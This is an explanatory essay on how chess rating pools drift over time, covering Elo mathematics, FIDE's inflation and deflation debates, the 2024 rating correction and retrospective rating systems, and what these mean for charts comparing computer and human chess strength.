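# Comparing AI and human skill across decades when rating pools drift

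## What a rating measures and how a pool drifts

A chess rating estimates a player's strength from results against other rated players. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system most of the chess world uses. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and FIDE, the World Chess Federation, in 1970; Go associations, football's governing body and AI researchers have since borrowed it. Computer programs can also have ratings, so chess is one of the few activities where a single curve can show machine ability over several decades, with human levels marked on it.

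Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* plots computer chess ratings from 1985. The curve climbs past four horizontal lines, which mark the ratings of a novice (800), an intermediate player (1700), an expert (2300) and the highest-rated human ever (2882). Its data page, *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), traces the numbers to a Swedish association that rates chess programs. The numbers up to 2019 were copied by hand from a Chess.com video. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses the same Swedish ratings and finds that computers overtook the best human players in 2006, nine years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The two dates are compatible because a player can win a match without having the higher rating.

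Whether 2006 is the right year depends on what the ratings measure. The top line on the chart is Magnus Carlsen's FIDE rating of 2882 from May 2014, extended back to 1985 as if it represented the same skill in both years. The programs' ratings come from a different list with different players.

### From a rating gap to a prediction

The Elo formula turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score in a game between them is

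$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. An expected score of 0.75 can mean three wins in four games, or two wins and two draws.

The Elo formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength $S$ and sets the probability that A beats B at $S_A/(S_A+S_B)$. *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) explains how to derive the formula from the model. A player who beats an opponent 75% of the time has three times the opponent's strength, so a ladder of players in which each beats the next one down at that rate has strengths of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Those numbers soon become unwieldy. Setting $S = 10^{R/400}$ puts them on a logarithmic scale, where each step on the ladder is about 191 points, and turns the Bradley–Terry fraction into the Elo formula. "Strength" here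 means only the odds of winning. Because the model gives each player a single number, it also cannot represent three players where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

For a worked game, take one from Ghita, in *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, an analysis of FIDE's rating lists from 2021 to 2025. An adult rated 1900 plays a junior rated 1500, and they draw. The gap is 400 points, so the formula gives the adult an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. FIDE works from a printed table based on a slightly different curve, and there the figure is 0.92. After the game each player's rating changes by the rule

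$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K\,(W - E)$$

in which $W$ is the actual score and $K$ sets how much one result counts. With a K of 20, which is what most adults have, the 1900 player's change is 20 × (0.5 − 0.92) = −8.4 points. A win would have earned 1.6.

Wise derives the update rule as an approximation to Bayes' theorem, with K equal to $\sigma^2 \ln(10)/400$, where σ is the standard deviation of the uncertainty about the player's true rating before the new games. A K of 20 corresponds to an uncertainty of about 59 points and a K of 40 to about 83. The rule is approximate because it computes the expected score from the old rating, while the derivation calls for the new one. The difference hardly matters over ten games but can be large over hundreds. Wise gives the example of a player who starts at 1250, has a K of 116 and scores 65% in 400 games against opponents also rated 1250.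 The classic rule moves that player to 8210, when the correct rating is about 1356. The regulations that FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024 guard against this by reducing K whenever K times the number of games in a rating period would exceed 700. Human players seldom come near that limit, but AI developers can easily pass it, as AlphaGo's developers did when they tested each new version of their Go program in a 400-game match against the previous best.

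### The arbitrary zero

If both players in the worked game were rated 1,000 points higher, at 2900 and 2500, the gap would still be 400, the expected score would still be 0.92, and the higher-rated player would still lose 8.4 points for the draw. A rating pool is a set of players whose ratings come from games among themselves. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in a pool changes no predictions, because they depend only on the differences between ratings. The position of zero is a convention.

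Regan, Macieja and Haworth point out in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that adding 1,000 to every FIDE rating in 1971, and to the starting ratings of everyone who joined later, would have left today's players in the same order. The starting ratings would have to change too because a federation's rules contain fixed numbers, which would have different effects if the ratings moved without them. Under FIDE's current regulations, K falls to 10 once a player reaches 2400, anyone who drops below 1400 leaves the list, and a newcomer's first rating includes two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. These numbers only weakly anchor the scale, because an imaginary opponent has no skill and a rating of 1800 reflects only the skill of the real players rated around 1800 that year.

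### Rank, skill and two kinds of inflation

Regan and colleagues distinguish between using a rating to indicate a player's world rank and using it to indicate their level of skill. Rank and skill correspond in any one month, but that relationship can change over decades, and "inflation" then has two meanings, one for each use.

Ratings have plainly inflated in the sense that a given rating now corresponds to a lower rank. Sonas (2009), in *Rating inflation*, counted the players whom FIDE rated at 2700 or more and found one in 1979 (Anatoly Karpov), six in 1994 and thirty-three in July 2009. Players rated 2700 used to be contenders for the world title, but now a few dozen people have that rating, and Regan and colleagues remark that some of them have never been invited to an elite event. Sonas prefers to measure inflation by rank too, by tracking the rating of whoever is fifth, fiftieth or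 hundredth on the list.

Skill inflation means that a given rating stands for weaker play than it once did, and skill deflation means that it stands for stronger play. The thirty-three players of 2009 are not enough to show whether either has happened. If each of them played as well as Karpov did in 1979, there would be rank inflation but no skill inflation. Regan and colleagues think this is roughly what happened and that today's players deserve their ratings. Sonas doubts it. The long dispute over chess inflation is therefore partly about what the word means and partly about how well people play.

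Which sense matters for a curve of AI progress depends on the question. Finding the year in which the best program passed the best human of that year requires only that year's human ratings and a sound way to put programs on the same scale, so drift in earlier years doesn't matter. But AI Impacts also estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to beyond the champion, which involves comparing ratings from the 1950s with ratings from 2006. Claims like this about duration or speed hold only if a given rating represented the same level of skill throughout the period.

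### How a pool drifts

A little bookkeeping makes the causes of drift easier to follow. Let $s_i$ be the true skill of player $i$, expressed on the scale as it stood at some starting date, and let $R_i$ be the player's current rating. The average error of a pool of $N$ players is then

$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i - s_i)$$

The pool inflates when the error $e$ rises and deflates when it falls. A rating list doesn't show a player's skill $s_i$, so $e$ helps us reason about drift but not measure it. When two players have the same K, one gains exactly what the other loses, so their game leaves the sum of the ratings unchanged. The error can therefore change only if players change in skill, enter or leave the pool, or face opponents with a different K, or if the federation adds points by decree.

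Underrated newcomers are the most familiar cause. Suppose ten adults all play at 1900 strength and have ratings of 1900. A junior joins at 1500 but already plays as well as they do. Over many games, the eleven ratings converge. Because the players only exchange points with one another, they all end at the average, 1864. Each adult has lost 36 points without playing any worse. The 8.4-point loss from a single draw was one step in this process. Ghita finds the corresponding pattern in FIDE's data, where players under 18 gained rating and those over 50 lost it fastest. He acknowledges that ageing accounts for some of this, but adds that juniors' gains slowed sharply after FIDE raised the lower ratings in March 2024, which ageing cannot explain. He also blames the pandemic, during which many juniors trained at home and came back to tournaments a few hundred points stronger than their ratings.

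If the junior stays for fifty years and declines to 1500 strength before leaving, the adults get all their points back, but most careers do not end that way. If a beginner joins a pool of 100 steady players at 1200, a fair rating at the time, rises to 2000, slips to 1800 in later years and retires, he has taken 800 points from the others and returned only 200. The other players are left 600 points short, an average of 6 points each. After ten careers like his, they are 60 points lower on average. To prevent this drop, the federation would have to add 600 points for each such career, but when someone joins, nobody knows how that career will end.

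A high rating floor pushes ratings up. For a long time FIDE listed no men below 2200. Sonas, who credits the argument to Nick Faulks, considers players whose real strength is 2000, who get on the list only if they have a lucky run in their first events. If one enters at 2260, his rating falls as his results return to normal, and by the time he drops off the list at 2200, his opponents have gained about 60 points. No unlucky player enters at 1740 to take those points back out. If twenty such players pass through a pool of 1,200 people every year, everyone gains a point a year on average. Sonas found that newcomers did lose points on average during their first 30 games, which fits the argument, though he could not say why the rate of inflation had changed so much over time. Lowering the floor stops most of this inflation but creates another source of drift, because, as ChessBase points out,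 it brings in many more young players.

The pool's total also changes when two players have different values of K. FIDE gives newcomers a K of 40 for their first 30 games, and juniors keep it through the year in which they turn 18 as long as they stay under 2300. Most other players have 20, and those who have reached 2400 have 10. In the drawn game the adult loses 8.4 points while a junior with a K of 40 gains 16.8, which adds 8.4 points to the pool. In general, a game between A and B adds $(K_A - K_B)(W_A - E_A)$ points. If the ratings are accurate, $W_A - E_A$ averages zero, so unequal K makes no difference in the long run. It creates points when the player with the higher K is underrated and destroys them when that player is overrated. In the pool of ten adults and one junior, if the junior had twice the adults' K, everyone would settle at about 1881 instead of 1864, which only halves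 the damage.

A pool in which everyone improves together is the hardest case. Suppose that all 100 members of a pool study the same new books and databases for ten years, and each improves by the equivalent of 100 points on the original scale. Their results against one another do not change, so their ratings do not either. Yet a player rated 1900 at the end would score about 64% against a player rated 1900 at the beginning, if the two could meet. Here $e$ has fallen by 100 with no effect on the results. A gain of this size is plausible. Regan and colleagues discuss the objection that Karpov and his rival Viktor Korchnoi would have played 50 to 100 points better with modern databases and opening books.

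AI Impacts remarks that the highest human rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. The programs very likely did improve Carlsen's skill, but they raised his rating only to the extent that he learned more from them than his opponents did.

Federations can also change ratings directly. Sonas recalls that in 1986 FIDE gave 100 points to every woman on its list except Susan Polgar. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced a one-time increase for all players rated between 1000 and 2000. Each player gained 40% of the difference between their rating and 2000, so a player at 1500 rose to 1700 and one at 1900 rose to 1940. In the worked game, this narrowed the rating gap from 400 points to 240, which lowered the adult's expected score from 0.92 to 0.80 and the adult's loss from the draw from 8.4 points to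 6. The increase corrected some of the deflation that underrated juniors had caused, but a plot of an amateur's rating through March 2024 will show a jump that doesn't reflect any change in play.

### Pools with no games between them

Two pools are disjoint if no player in one has ever played anyone in the other. For example, two islands might each have a chess club that sets its average rating at 1500, with schoolchildren in one club and masters in the other. Each club's ratings predict its own results well. Adding 700 points to every master's rating would not change the predictions within either club, so the game records fit any gap between the clubs equally well. More games within each club would not determine the gap either. Until something links the two pools, the difference between a 1500 on one island and a 1500 on the other is undefined.

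A match between the clubs, or a player who has games in both, can link their ratings. Without either, one can assume that a certain player, or the average of a certain group, is equal in both clubs, but the comparison is then only as good as that assumption. Players of 1900 and 2000 have the same problem, since they never met and are connected only by a chain of players with overlapping careers.

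FIDE publishes a single rating list, but relatively few games connect its national pools. Ghita calculates that in 2025 more than 80% of FIDE-rated games were between players of the same federation. From nearly 200,000 international games, he estimates that Vietnamese players are underrated by 101 points and Chinese players by 100, while Swiss and Austrian players are overrated by 64. If these estimates are right, a Vietnamese and a Swiss player both rated 1900 differ by 165 points in strength, and the Vietnamese player should score about 72% against the Swiss player. The estimates come from players who compete internationally. Ambitious juniors who go abroad may be more underrated than compatriots who stay at home, in which case the national figures are too large.

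A link between rating pools also needs enough games, and neither side can win them all. Wise notes that it takes hundreds of games to detect a 20-point difference reliably. If one side wins every game, the formula gives no finite rating difference, because only an infinite gap produces an expected score of exactly 1. FIDE's regulations treat the difference in that case as "necessarily indeterminate" and use a notional figure of 800. So if a program beats every human it plays, the results put a lower limit on its lead but no upper limit.

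## Testing whether a human rating pool has drifted

A chess federation records ratings, game results, birth dates and the month each player joined the list, but not true skill, so researchers have to infer a pool's average error $e$. Four checks use only those records: counting the players above some rating, following newcomers through their first games, comparing results by age, and testing whether favourites score what the formula predicts. Researchers have run all four on FIDE's data. The best-known result, from 2011, was that ratings had not inflated, but later work mostly points to deflation.

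### Counting players above a threshold

The easiest check is to count the players rated at or above a fixed number, such as 2700. Nobody reached 2700 on the 1981 list, which Karpov led with 2695. Thirty years later, Regan and colleagues counted 45 players who had. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a consulting report for FIDE, Sonas (2023) found about 40 on each monthly list in 2022 and 2023. Chess.com's *Arjun Returns To Top 10 In June Rating List* (2026) prints the top 100 for June 2026, which includes 33 players rated 2700 or higher.

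| Rating list | Players at 2700 or more | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1 | Sonas, in 2009 |
| 1981 | 0 | Regan and colleagues |
| 1994 | 6 | Sonas, in 2009 |
| January 2001 | 12 | ChessBase |
| January 2007 | 21 | ChessBase |
| July 2009 | 33 | Sonas, in 2009 |
| 2011 | 45 | Regan and colleagues |
| January 2017 | 44 | ChessBase |
| 2022–2023 | about 40 | Sonas |
| June 2026 | 33 | *Arjun Returns To Top 10 In June Rating List* |

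The number is back at its 2009 level. Some of the recent drop may come from a difference in counting, because Sonas includes inactive players and published top-100 lists normally leave them out.

A head count shows rank inflation directly. It is a weak instrument for skill inflation, because the number of players above a line rises when more people take up chess, when people play better and when the scale slips. The size of the last effect is easy to estimate. Let $M$ be the number of players whose true skill is above the line and $N$ the number whose rating is. If the players thin out by a constant proportion $\lambda$ with each extra point, then

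$$N \approx M \exp(\lambda e)$$

Sonas's counts for January 2022 imply about 20,600 players rated 2200 or more and about 260 rated 2600 or more. The count falls by a factor of 79 over those 400 points, so $\lambda$ is about 0.011, and ten points of drift change the count by about a tenth. The count falls faster near the top, by a factor of about six and a half from 2600 to 2700. At that rate, a loss of only 17 points across the elite would be enough to cut the count from 45 to 33.

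The highest single rating is an even less useful measure of the pool, because it also depends on one person's form. Carlsen's rating fell from 2841 in June 2026 to 2804 in December, his lowest since November 2010 according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026).

### The population model

Regan and colleagues tried to separate the growth of chess from the movement of the scale. They borrowed a method from Derek de Solla Price, who studied the growth of science. A population without limits grows in proportion to its size, and one with limits follows a logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. If $N$ is the number of players rated 2203 or more, the model is

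$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN - bN^2, \qquad N(t) = \frac{N_{\max}}{1 + c\,\exp(-at)}$$

with a ceiling $N_{\max} = a/b$. The first term stands for recruitment. The second stands for crowding, and it grows with the square of $N$ because every member competes with every other. They set the threshold at 2203 because FIDE later admitted players far below 2200, and the group above that line was the one they could follow through the whole period.

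The model has three adjustable parameters and closely fitted the long series of counts, with a ceiling near 22,250 masters. The list already held almost 21,000, or 94% of the ceiling, so Regan and colleagues predicted that the number would not grow much further. They concluded that population growth explains the counts without any inflation, and their evidence from the quality of players' moves also supported this conclusion.

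The prediction of little growth came true. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, the final report on the same project for FIDE, counted the players rated 2200 or more on every January list since 2010 and always found between 20,000 and 21,000, with 20,088 in January 2024. But the count never approached the ceiling. It fell every year after 2018, and a logistic curve of this kind never falls. FIDE raised its lower ratings after the January 2024 list and before the next January list, so later counts can't test the model's prediction separately from the effects of that change.

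Even if the count had stayed on the curve, the fit would not have shown that skill at a given rating was constant. Smooth drift multiplies the count by a smooth factor, and the curve's three free parameters can fit much of that change. Suppose the number of people whose skill matched a 2010 rating of 2200 had grown by half by 2024. With $\lambda$ at 0.011, about 37 points of deflation would have cancelled that growth, and the flat count would have looked like a population at its natural limit.

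Until 1993 FIDE listed no men below 2205, so in the early part of the curve the number of players at 2203 or more was close to the size of the whole men's list. That number could rise because more tournaments and federations sent in results, regardless of the standard of play. The ceiling could also reflect a shortage of rating points rather than a limit on talent, because players mostly take points from one another.

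Sonas thinks this is what happened. Since 2010 the number of players rated below 1800 has grown enormously and the number between 1800 and 2199 has grown moderately, and he finds it hard to believe that almost none of the new players reached master strength. His argument is weakened because some of the growth below 1800 came from FIDE listing people who had been playing all along. The growth between 1800 and 2199 is better evidence, since FIDE already admitted players at 1800 by 2001. He counts about 44,000 players rated between 2000 and 2399 in January 2004 and about 66,000 in January 2019.

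Over roughly the same years, the average number of new grandmasters per year did not change. The title requires a rating of 2500, among other things. FIDE awarded 218 grandmaster titles from 2002 to 2005, 436 from 2008 to 2015 and 218 from 2016 to 2019, which is 54.5 a year in each period. Michal Krasenkow, a grandmaster who opposed Sonas's plans for raising ratings, had pointed out how steady the number was and thought it meant that nothing was wrong at the top. Sonas found it worrying that a player base 50% larger had not produced new grandmasters any faster.

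Sonas also tracked individual players as they crossed rating boundaries, which is more informative than comparing totals. In January 2022, 222 players were rated between 2600 and 2699. By August 2023, 45 of them had fallen below 2600 and 6 had climbed above 2700, while 20 other players had risen into the range and 9 had dropped into it, leaving 200. The number of players rated 2600 or higher fell from 269 in November 2020 to 234 in October 2023.

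A rule change may account for some of that decline. FIDE treats any rating gap above 400 points as if it were 400, which keeps a favourite's expected score from going above 0.92. In January 2022 it limited this protection to one game per tournament. A player rated 2500 with a K of 10 who met several opponents rated 1900 then lost about half a rating point more than under the old rule in every game but one, whatever his results. The decline began before 2022, so the rule cannot be the whole cause, but a trend line that starts in January 2022, as Sonas's does, includes the rule's full effect.

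### Newcomers and the falling floor

According to Voigt's *The Elo ratings* (2021), FIDE lowered its rating floor from 2205 to 2005 in 1993, then to 1800 in 2001, 1600 in 2004, 1400 in 2006 and eventually 1000. Chess.com's *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* dates the cut to 1000 to 2012. Each cut brought in more underrated juniors, who deflate the pool, and reduced the inflation caused by lucky entrants. Voigt compared the quality of moves by players with the same rating, and dates the start of deflation to the years after the floor reached 1600.

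Sonas tested this by tracking how players' ratings changed over their first 15 games after getting a rating. From 2010 to 2013, those who entered between 1100 and 1199 gained 22 points on average, so they scored about 0.05 per game more than the formula expected. Those who entered above 2000 lost points, though many must have been young and improving. The first group's initial ratings had been too low and the second group's too high, and the two errors roughly cancelled. At that time, 46% of new ratings fell between 1600 and 1899.

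From 2015 to 2019 the balance no longer held. The most common entry ratings were now between 1000 and 1199, where newcomers made their largest early gains, and few people entered with ratings high enough to give points back. Sonas calls the result a "deflation engine", and the same pattern continued from 2020 to 2022.

The check shows whether newcomers are draining points from the pool and at which entry ratings. It does not distinguish newcomers who were underrated at entry from those who improved during the 15 games, though their opponents lose points in both cases. It also does not measure the total drain, because a junior may keep gaining points for ten years after those games.

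Exit ratings are harder to use. FIDE seldom removes anyone, and a player who stops playing keeps his last rating indefinitely. The grandmaster Keith Arkell complained to FIDE in 2023 that, after twelve years of deflation, an inactive 2500 player could be weaker than an active 2400 player. If he is right, a single month's list mixes ratings earned under different standards, and any head count that includes inactive players has the same problem. It is also hard to say when a player has left. One can treat the last rated game as the exit and compare the player's first and last ratings, but a career gain of 800 points doesn't show whether the pool has drifted unless one also knows how much skill the player still had at the end.

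### Results by age

Sonas compared actual and expected scores by age in all FIDE-rated games from 2015 through 2021. Players up to about 29 scored more than their ratings predicted, and older ones scored less. Those aged 35 to 37, for instance, were expected to score 55.5% but scored 53.7%. Between 20 and 38 the deviation stayed within two percentage points, and for that age range as a whole the expected and actual scores were both 55.2%. Elo wrote in his 1978 book that players peak around 36, but Sonas infers that they now peak much younger.

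They may well do, but these figures cannot establish it. In any game, one player's surplus over the expected score is the other's shortfall, so the surpluses add up to zero over the pool whether it is drifting or not. The age curve shows who takes points from whom. And the age at which players stop gaining is not necessarily the age at which they stop improving. Once a player's rating has settled, it changes roughly by the change in skill plus the drift of the pool:

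$$\Delta R_i \approx \Delta s_i + \Delta e$$

If a pool deflates by 5 points a year, a 29-year-old who still improves by 5 points a year has a flat rating, and his real peak comes later. Some of the apparent move in peak age from 36 to 29 could therefore be due to deflation. Telling how much would require an outside measure of skill.

The age curve is more useful as a filter, because it identifies a group whose gains and losses balance. The other checks can then use only games within that group.

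### Whether favourites score as predicted

The last check compares the favourites' average score in all games with a given rating gap to the score expected from the rating formula. According to FIDE's table, a player 200 points ahead should score 76%, but Sonas found that such players scored 68% in the five years up to the end of 2023. The shortfall already existed fifteen years earlier and grew in each later period he examined.

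Most of his work concerns players below 2000, where the shortfall is largest. Players rated near 1000 should score 8% against opponents rated near 1400 but scored 19%, as a player rated 1144 would be expected to. Players rated near 2200 performed like players rated 1865 against the same opponents. The two groups were 1,200 points apart in rating but only about 700 points apart in performance.

Macieja, a grandmaster who co-wrote the 2011 paper, objected that young players improve faster than their ratings rise and tend to be low on the list, while older players decline and tend to be higher up. Favourites would then underperform because of ordinary human ageing, even if no fault had accumulated in the ratings.

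Sonas replied by repeating the analysis with games from 2022 and 2023 in which both players were between 20 and 38. He divided players below 2000 into bands 200 points wide and compared results between neighbouring bands. The lower-rated player had an expected score of 25% or 26% but actually scored 34%, which corresponds to a gap of 117 points, about 40% less than the published gap. The result hardly varied across the four pairs of bands. He then computed the corrections that would make all the bands consistent. Players around 1060 needed 378 more points, those around 1154 needed 336, and the other corrections fell close to a straight line that reached zero near 2000. Including juniors and seniors would have made the slope 42% instead of 38%, so Macieja's effect is real but small.

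The age filter does not remove every improving player. A 25-year-old rated 1060 may well have just taken up the game, and adult beginners improve too. That could explain part of the gap in the lowest band, but it is a poor explanation for an equally large gap between players rated 1600 to 1799 and those rated 1800 to 1999.

Random error in the ratings also makes favourites underperform, even in a pool that has never drifted, because the higher-rated player is more likely to be overrated. The effect is modest. If players' true strengths have a standard deviation of 300 points and each rating has an uncertainty of 83, which corresponds to a K of 40, the real gap between two players averages about 93% of the published gap, whereas Sonas found 60%.

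His comparison over time is harder to explain away, because it applies the same test to different years. He took the games in which a player rated 2400 to 2799 was at least 412 points ahead. These favourites scored more than 95% in 2010 and 2011, 94.2% in 2016 and 2017, and 92.1% in 2022 and 2023. By the Elo formula, the first score corresponds to a lead of about 510 points and the last to about 430. The average rating gap in these games may have changed a little between the periods, but the decline is clear enough.

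Regan accepts the finding for the lower part of the list. In Krunic's *Interview with Ken Regan* (2024), he said that rating differences below 2000 are overstated and that games between players above 2000 are relatively free of the problem. This is compatible with the 2011 paper, whose population test used only players above 2200.

The check detects stretching, when one part of the pool drifts more than another, but not drift that affects everybody equally, as when a whole pool improves together. It also can't show which part has moved. Sonas's corrections assume that players above 2000 are rated correctly, so players at 1000 come out as 400 points too low. If he had assumed that players at 1000 were rated correctly, the same results would have made a 2000 player 400 points too high. He therefore avoids calling any group overrated or underrated, and he thinks "downward expansion" may be a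 better term than deflation. His case that the top has moved too depends on the head counts.

### The 2024 correction and after

FIDE acted on this analysis in March 2024. A one-time increase compressed ratings between 1000 and 2000 into a 600-point range, as Sonas had proposed. FIDE also raised the floor to 1400 to keep the bottom of the range from filling up again, capped first ratings at 2200, and restored favourites' protection in every game with a rating gap above 400 points. Every newcomer's first rating now includes two imaginary draws. Sonas had suggested this about a dozen years earlier, with opponents rated 1600, but officials rejected it partly because that rating seemed arbitrary.

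He tested the plan by building a simulator that started from the January 2008 list and replayed every reported result under FIDE's rules. It closely reproduced the real distributions, so he could use it to test different rules. If the correction had been in place from January 2022, the gap between favourites' actual and expected scores over the next two years would have shrunk by about two-thirds. He estimates total deflation at about 110 million points, of which the correction restored about 70 million.

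The correction gave no points directly to players rated above 2000. Sonas did not want to change the ratings of professionals or the titles that depend on them, and expected the new points to reach higher-rated players through games. In a simulation that applied the correction in 2017, the number of players rated 2600 or more rose by 1 by January 2023, when in reality it fell by 42. The simulator assumes that people would have entered the same tournaments and got the same results with different ratings, which becomes less plausible with each simulated year. It also measures only how well a set of ratings predicts results, not how skilled the players are.

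The correction breaks the time series of everyone it touched. For a player below 2000, the new rating was

$$R_{\text{new}} = 0.6\,R_{\text{old}} + 800$$

Suppose a club player was rated 1450 in February 2024 and 1700 at the end of 2025. His rating rose 250 points, but 220 of them came from the correction on 1 March 2024, which moved him from 1450 to 1670. He gained only the other 30 by playing. Those 30 points equal 50 on the old scale, because the correction compressed rating differences as well as raising ratings. A trend line through the raw numbers therefore exaggerates his progress by a factor of five on the old scale and about eight on the new one.

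Converting the ratings on one side of the break to the other side's scale before plotting fixes this. On the old scale, his ratings run from 1450 to 1500. The conversion is exact for the day of the change and gets less reliable afterwards, since the new pool can drift too.

Horizontal lines that mark human skill levels on a chart need the same care. If a chart marks an intermediate player at 1700 on the current FIDE scale, the line represents someone rated 1500 on the old list, while someone rated 1700 on the old list is now rated 1820. A program's rating passing that line in the 1980s therefore doesn't show that the program was stronger than a player rated 1700 now.

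Critics doubted that a one-time correction would last. Otto Milvang, whose objections Chess.com reported, argued that the problem was not low-rated players as such but the lack of any mechanism that adds points when players improve, which raising the floor does not provide. Sonas partly agrees. When two juniors with the same K play each other, they only exchange points, so the pool gains nothing even if both have improved since their last tournament.

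Since 1976, Scotland's chess federation has added points to a junior's rating, depending on age, before calculating what the junior's opponent should score. If two juniors rated 1000 draw and the addition for their age is 100 points, each has an expected score of 0.36 against an opponent who counts as 1100. With a K of 40, each gains 5.6 points, which adds 11.2 points to the pool. Under FIDE's rules, the same draw changes neither rating. The Scottish federation has to guess in advance how fast children of each age improve. If the guess is too low, some deflation remains, and if it is too high, the pool inflates. Sonas thought that FIDE might eventually need something similar but preferred to keep the calculation simple enough for players to do themselves.

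A national list can also drift from FIDE's while the same people are on both. In their study of the 2011 Canadian Open, Regan and colleagues list 36 strong players with both ratings, who averaged 2486 on the Canadian list and 2392 on FIDE's. Comparing the lists reveals this 94-point gap but not which list moved. A common explanation is that Canadians had few chances to play in FIDE-rated events, so their FIDE ratings lagged behind their skill.

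FIDE has kept changing its rating rules since 2024. In rapid and blitz chess, which have separate ratings, it stopped rating games with a gap of 600 points or more if one player is above 2600 (Chess.com, *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*). In October 2025, players rated 2650 or more lost the 400-point protection in standard chess, according to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025). A win against an opponent 600 points lower used to earn them 0.8 points and now earns 0.2. FIDE officials have also discussed "rating decay", which would gradually lower the ratings of inactive players. That would leave fewer stale ratings, but it would also lower players' ratings in months when they had played no games.

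For 2026, FIDE allowed certain major events to count as standard chess with 45 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move, which is faster than the traditional pace. Carlsen lost almost 20 rating points in the "Fast Classic" part of an event in Budapest, apparently under this kind of time limit. Standard ratings from 2026 on therefore measure a slightly different mix of abilities. None of the four checks would detect this change as drift, because the faster games are rated in the same pool and the favourites may still score as predicted.

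## Re-rating past players from game results

The checks on FIDE's records can show that a pool has drifted, but not what rating a player of 1972 should have had. Retrospective rating tries to work this out by estimating strength at every date from the whole record of games, including later ones. The idea is as old as FIDE's list. Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues recount in *TrueSkill Through Time* that Elo got starting ratings for the first players on the list by fitting smooth curves to their old results.

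### Why a forward update leaves old errors in place

Elo's update rule adjusts a player's rating after each game and does not re-evaluate earlier games. Coulom illustrates the problem in *Whole-History Rating* with two players, A and B, who join a pool together and play many games, but only against each other. Their results establish the gap between them, but their level relative to other players remains uncertain. A then enters tournaments with established players, and her rating climbs 400 points. B's rating should climb too, because the earlier games showed that the two were equally strong. It stays the same, because Elo changes a player's rating only after a game and B hasn't played any since.

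TrueSkill, the system Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live, has the same flaw. Dangauthier and colleagues point out that a player never gets more credit for a past win if the opponent later turns out to be very strong.

*TrueSkill Through Time* (Landfried and Mocskos, 2025), which accompanies their software for the method, gives an example in which player A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, while nobody's skill changes. The results are symmetrical, so all three players should get equal ratings. The forward-only method rates A at 3.3 after the first game and −2.7 after the last, on a scale where a one-point lead means a 76% chance of winning. When the program goes over the games in both directions until the ratings settle, all three players end at zero, with less uncertainty.

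### Elo's five-year tables and Chessmetrics

Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, collected every master tournament and match result he could find. He put the games of about 100 masters into one table for each five-year period, with about 20 players in the early tables and more than 70 in those for the 1950s and 1960s. He had so few results from the time of Paul Morphy, the American who dominated chess in the late 1850s, that he combined 1846 to 1862 into a single table and added exhibition games. He used successive approximation to find the ratings in each table that agreed with all the scores. He then linked the tables by least squares, using the players who appeared in more than one.

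The linking works only if the linking players' strength stays the same. Elo argued that master careers often last 25 years or more, and that for ten to fifteen of those years a master's average performance hardly changes after adjusting for age. He compared himself to a surveyor who measures two peaks hidden from each other by way of the ground between them.

A performance average measures a player only against contemporaries. If all the masters of a generation improve at the same pace, their averages stay flat, so the stability that Elo observed does not show that skill was stable. Elo wrote that masters have to keep absorbing new knowledge throughout their careers to stay competitive. He also conceded that one could somewhat inflate or deflate the curves for any one decade, though he thought the need to agree with the neighbouring decades severely limited this.

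As a check, Elo compared his ratings with the results of 114 long matches. Only nine missed the predicted score by more than one standard deviation, and none came close to missing by two. He took this as a sign of consistency over a century, but the agreement is too close. By chance alone, about 36 of the matches should have missed by more than one standard deviation. Elo calculated the standard deviations as if draws did not exist, which makes them too large, but even with draws in half the games, about 18 should have missed. The results probably fit so well because he had already used the same matches to work out the ratings. The check also can't detect drift between eras, because the two players in a match are contemporaries, and adding 100 points to everybody's rating after 1900 would not have changed any of the predictions.

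Sonas's Chessmetrics does less to connect distant periods. Surf Wiki's *Chessmetrics* describes it as a weighted average of results, adjusted for the opponents' ratings. A game's weight falls linearly from full to zero over the two years after it is played. Ten extra percentage points of score add 85 rating points, compared with 70 in the Elo formula for an improvement from 50% to 60%. Dangauthier and colleagues class Chessmetrics as a forward-only method because it ignores later games, so it would leave player B's rating unchanged. A two-year window works for judging who dominated chess in a given year, but not for judging whether a 2700 opponent in 1921 was as strong as a 2700 opponent in 1971.

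### Imaginary draws and the random walk

ChessBase's *Rod Edwards historical chess ratings* (2016) explains how Edwards, a mathematician at the University of Victoria, connects ratings from different years. His Edo system treats one person in successive years as different players and joins them with an imaginary match. For example, it adds a 30-game match between Staunton in 1844 and Staunton in 1845, tied 15–15. A program then solves the Bradley–Terry model for all players and years at once. A further adjustment pulls players with few games towards the middle of the range, because very high and very low strengths are rare.

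The longer the imaginary match, the less a player's rating can change from year to year. In the Bradley–Terry model, a tied match of $n$ games estimates the gap between two players with a standard deviation of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ Elo points. The Edo system uses 30 games, which gives 63 points, so a 60-point change in a year carries little penalty, but a 200-point jump is very unlikely without strong results to support it.

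Edwards says he has definite results for only a few players before about 1840 or 1850, so many strong players are missing from his early lists. Alexandre has the highest Edo rating for 1818, but Edwards says Deschapelles was certainly stronger that year. The ratings also change whenever Edwards finds new results, so anyone who plots them should record the date of the version.

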